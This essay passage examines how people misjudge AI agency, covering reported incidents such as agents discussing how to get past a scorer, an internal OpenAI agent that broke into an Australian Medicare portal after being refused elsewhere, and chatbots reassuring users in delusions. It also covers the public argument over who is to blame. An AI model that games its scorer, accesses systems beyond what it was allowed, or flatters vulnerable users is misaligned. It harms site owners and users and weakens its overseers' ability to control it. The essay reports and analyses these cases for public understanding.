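Much of the harm did not last in the main experiment. After all four models went through the same post-training, the one trained on more text about bad AI made fewer harmful choices than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. But they also report that when such documents were added near the end of pre-training, some ways of adding them led to an increase in harmful choices that lasted through post-training. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained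 on them chose the harmful answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline.

These were small models answering questions with two possible answers, without tools, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each version. Choosing an answer is also very different from breaking into a company. Still, the results give some support to the idea that stories about hostile AI help cause the behaviour people fear. If so, the projection claim would be partly right, because the hostility would have come from human imagination, but once training had put it into the machine's behaviour, people who saw it there would no longer be projecting.

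METR's report doesn't show that stories played any part in what happened at Hugging Face. The agents wrote about obeying the "collective" and accepting "permadeath", a gaming term for a character's permanent death, so they had picked up some of the vocabulary of fiction and games. But they used it while discussing how to get past a scorer, and a model trained on human writing learns its words from that writing. To find out whether the stories affected what the agents did, researchers would have to train a comparable model without those stories and give it the same impossible tasks.

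## What goes wrong when agency is misjudged

People can be wrong about agency in two directions. They can treat something as an agent when it isn't one, or treat an agent as a mere thing. Together with the two ways of being right, this gives four outcomes:

| | People treat it as an agent | People treat it as a mere thing |
|---|---|---|
| It is an agent | A shepherd expects the wolf to look for gaps in the fence | A shepherd mends one gap and assumes the wolf will give up |
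| It is not an agent | A driver thrashes his car for letting him down | A driver has the car repaired |

The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) compares Sam Altman to Basil Fawlty, the hotel-keeper in a British television comedy, because the AI industry tends to blame its models for behaviour their makers should have expected.

AI systems fit the table less neatly than wolves and cars because there is more than one kind of agency. The agents in the 2026 incidents had minimal agency, but nobody has shown that they had motives of their own. People can therefore make both mistakes about the same system. They may learn that an agent got round a barrier and decide that it resented being shut in, or they may know that it doesn't resent anything and decide that one barrier is enough.

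### Blaming the machine

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

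Several writers objected when journalists and politicians called the agent "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that the word lets companies like OpenAI escape blame. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) advised reporters against hyping the supposed humanity of machines. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, had already made a similar complaint about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents "felt" frustration and "sacrificed" themselves for the swarm. She thought this science-fiction story distracted people from the failures of OpenAI's staff, who had spotted warning signs months earlier and not acted on them.

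OpenAI's wording gives the critics some support. Its email to the Australian agency said "an OpenAI model identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, and a spokesman said its "models took actions we did not intend". If the company was using the machine as a scapegoat, this should have been clearest on 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee.

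Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes Kwon's opening apology, in which he said that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". He continued: "That should not have happened. We also should have handled our response better." Kwon accepted blame on the company's behalf for its response, but did not say who was at fault for the access itself.

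His answers to the committee followed much the same pattern. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, but he called the break-in itself accidental and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explained that staff had gone to their technical counterparts rather than ministers because they saw "a technical situation".

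Kwon was vaguer about who had caused the break-in than about who had been slow to report it. But he hardly blamed the machine. He apologised on the company's behalf, described new precautions in training, and supported compulsory reporting of such incidents. Calling the break-in an accident is also hard to reconcile with calling the agent a rogue, since rogues act on purpose.

The government used stronger language than Kwon. In November the Prime Minister's office wrote of "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Yet its response targeted companies. It announced a regulator with the power to penalise them, and is considering compulsory reporting and a new offence of failing to prevent such harm. The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue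 that they did not know the computer was loaded.

OpenAI will probably escape punishment this time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. In October, the government was still considering whether it had. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Belief that the machine itself was guilty doesn't seem to be why OpenAI will avoid punishment.

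The Irish Times writes that one may as well blame a bullet for a shooting. The comparison rightly puts the blame on people, but it describes the agent badly, because a bullet can't look for another route when its path is blocked. A dog is a closer comparison, since it might try another window if the first is shut, and its owner can still be liable for what it does inside. Australia already has an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty because somebody acting for it paid the bribe. A company can therefore be responsible for an agent's behaviour without anyone denying that the agent acted.

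Wording can still affect how people assign responsibility. After Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 in 2018, Ziv Epstein and colleagues ran experiments about a similar artwork. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how participants divided credit and responsibility between the machine and the people involved. But the participants were making quick judgements about art, whereas Australian politicians had months to think and pursued the company even while they talked about a rogue agent.

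### Trusting it and confiding in it

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, fears that people will hand their decisions over to a superintelligence, an outcome he calls a "technocratic theocracy". The machine would have immense computing power, access to vast amounts of information and a presence on every connected device. People might mistake these for a god's omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence, conclude that the machine is infallible, and stop questioning it. Uyar imagines a superintelligence that has ended a Third World War and prevented a dozen other wars, and asks what the masses would think if it then listed 100 people to kill tomorrow for the good of future generations.

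This is a conjecture about a machine that does not exist. Uyar's example also suggests that people can defer to a machine without thinking of it as a god. He points out that nobody checks a one-dollar calculator when it multiplies two five-digit numbers. People trust the calculator because it is nearly always right, and nobody thinks it has a will.

Problems arise when people trust a machine that is often wrong. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a room, and then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the way they had come in. All 26 followed it, including the half who had just watched it get lost.

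A more recent case comes from the AI Incident Database's *General public of Australia*. The consultancy Deloitte produced a $439,000 report on welfare compliance for the Australian government. Academics reportedly found that it cited works that don't exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee. Leaving the references unchecked would have been enough for this to happen, even if nobody at Deloitte thought the program had a mind.

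When people confide in a chatbot, it often matters to them that somebody seems to be there. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her "You're not crazy." She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several.

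Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for signs of harm from chatbots. They found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, and delusions were the most common problem. That is a small share, but doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the records may miss many cases. The records also can't show whether a chatbot made a patient ill or the patient was already ill before turning to one.

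OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate relies on the company's own detection methods. Many of these people might have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT, so the figure is a better estimate of how many vulnerable people use the chatbot than of how many it has harmed.

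Some of these delusions are not about the machine's mind. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose case The New York Times reported in 2025, spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked it whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. A friend's agreement is some evidence that we are right, because the friend might have disagreed. Agreement from a chatbot that was rewarded in training for pleasing people is much weaker evidence, and Brooks seems to have mistaken it for an independent opinion.

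### The people behind the creature

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) says that belief in an artificial creature hides the people who make it work, and he uses translation as an example. For three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching phrases in new documents against a huge collection of human translations. Because news and slang change every day, translation services kept needing new examples from millions of translators, who were neither told nor paid.

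Companies then presented their services as characters, with names such as Siri and Cortana. Lanier argues that people can believe in a freestanding creature only if they ignore the translators, whose earnings were falling even though the system still needed them. He compares this to workers who build pyramids in the service of a god but actually serve an elite.

Lanier's economic complaint also applies to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of other people's writing. But it doesn't settle whether a machine is an agent, since a guide dog learns its skill from trainers and still finds its own way round a hole in the pavement.

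He also thought AI was probably more of a threat as a "fake thing" than it would be if it were real. He expected "mass incompetence" instead of Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. His evidence came from programs such as Netflix's recommendation engine, which he said distracted viewers from how few films were available. Mass incompetence is a fair description of a government report with invented references, but it describes an agent that breaks into a government portal less well.

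In 2020 Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford described a related illusion they called enchanted determinism. People claim that a deep learning system predicts better than any human, and that nobody can fully explain how. Together, these claims make the system sound like magic that is always right. One of their cases is a study in which a program guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Critics argued that glasses, make-up and camera angle could explain much of the program's success.

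Campolo and Crawford argue that the enchantment protects a system's makers from having to answer for it, while the system's classifications still give them power over people. This can happen even if everybody agrees that the program has no will, so persuading people to stop anthropomorphising AI would not be enough. They would also need to ask what the program measures and who decided to use it.

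### Seeing too little

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" in the 1990s for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of ourselves. He accepted that people often make the opposite mistake and see too much of themselves in animals. The fish called kissing gouramis, for example, are usually fighting when they press their mouths together. But chimpanzees also kiss, often to make up after a quarrel, and he thought scientists who would only call this "mouth-to-mouth contact" were avoiding the obvious.

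De Waal's main argument is that chimpanzees and humans share a fairly recent ancestor, so if they behave alike in similar situations, similar processes are probably at work in both. This argument does not apply to language models, which share no ancestor with us and sound like us because they learned from our writing. Still, people can make the same mistake about a machine if they are so sure of what it lacks that they overlook how it behaves.

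People who mistake an AI agent for a tool may protect a website in a way that only stops tools. When a website refuses a request from an ordinary program, the program usually stops. But OpenAI's agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to the Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* After one health agency kept it out, it went on to another.

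OpenAI didn't catch the agent at the time either. It found the break-in nearly two months later, while reviewing billions of past runs. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they aren't meant to. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to a more recent hack within 48 hours.

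The Medicare portal had a flaw that a human hacker could have used, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Ordinary bad security may explain most of the break-in, so we can't say that a mistaken theory of agency caused it. But the new alarm makes sense only for a system that might do something its instructions did not mention. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* contrasts research on giving AI the right objectives with research on controlling it from outside. People who work on control have to ask what the system would try if a barrier stopped it, and they can't ask that if they regard the system as a tool like a hammer.

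People who deny that machines have agency may also dismiss warnings because of how they are worded. When someone warns that an AI will want to avoid being switched off, a critic may answer that AI doesn't want anything, without considering what the AI would do to prevent it. Searle's reply to Bostrom was roughly like this. He argued that machines can't have malice, but Bostrom's paper-clip machine could do harm without it.

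Higgins comes close to the same mistake. He writes that AI cannot "take independent actions", then describes agents that, after failing at their tasks, got into outside databases in ways OpenAI did not predict. He is right to hold OpenAI responsible, but someone who took his claim about independent action literally would have no reason to expect more break-ins.

The Irish Times column is more consistent than its bullet suggests. It argues that nobody should have been surprised when the agent tried one approach after another, because AIs exist to achieve objectives. This predicts the agent's behavior from its goal, which is how the intentional stance works. The case against OpenAI depends on that prediction, because the company is at fault largely for failing to foresee what such a system would do.

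### Three descriptions of one break-in

Writers who want to avoid both mistakes have at least three ways of describing what happened in Australia:

| Kind of description | Example |
|---|---|
| Mechanical | Software running a language model sent requests that made a server carry out commands and return files |
| Capacity by capacity | The system could change its approach after a refusal and exploit a flaw in a server; the incident is no evidence that it had feelings |
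| Provisionally intentional | The agent acted as if it wanted the spending figures and would look elsewhere when refused |

The mechanical description attributes the least agency to the machine, and it suits an engineer who has to repair the portal. But it doesn't help predict what the software will do once the flaw is fixed. It can also obscure people's role as much as calling the machine a rogue does. "Unauthorised access occurred", for example, attributes the access to neither the machine nor OpenAI.

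*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends describing each of an AI system's capacities separately, based on how the system is organised and what it has been shown to do. The review groups 21 concerns about anthropomorphism under five headings: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. It proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy but still gets its objectives and constraints from people. The term acknowledges that the machine acts, but does not imply that it has humanlike intentions or deserves blame.

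Describing capacities one by one is probably the most accurate approach, but it is slow because researchers have to test each one, and the public will talk about a break-in before the results are in. Words such as "planning" and "reasoning" also revive the dispute about agency on a smaller scale. Even "agentic tool" can mislead. OpenAI gave the agent the objective of gathering public information, but readers would not expect from the term that the agent would go after files that were not public.

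The intentional description is the quickest to understand and the best for predicting what comes next, provided that whoever uses it also says what would show it to be wrong. If the agent was after spending figures, it should have stopped once it had them. According to OpenAI's email, the model also created a small test file on the server and read it back. It may have been checking that the flaw worked, or it may have been doing something else as well. An investigator who has stated the supposed goal openly will know to find out.

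The words "as if" tend to get lost when people repeat a description of what an AI agent did. An investigator might write that the agent acted as if it wanted the data, a reporter might shorten this to "the agent wanted the data", and a reader might then imagine something trapped and frustrated. According to the review, even experts slip into intentional language and so assume the agency that is in dispute. It is uncertain how much harm this does, since Hou and colleagues found that a few pages of humanlike wording hardly changed people's views of AI.

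For anyone deciding how to guard a website, provisionally using the intentional stance seems worthwhile despite that drawback, because the other descriptions either leave out what the system will try next or are too slow a way to predict it. Anyone deciding who should answer for the damage also needs a description that includes the people involved, such as "OpenAI ran an agent without its usual safeguards, and when one website kept the agent out, it broke into another."
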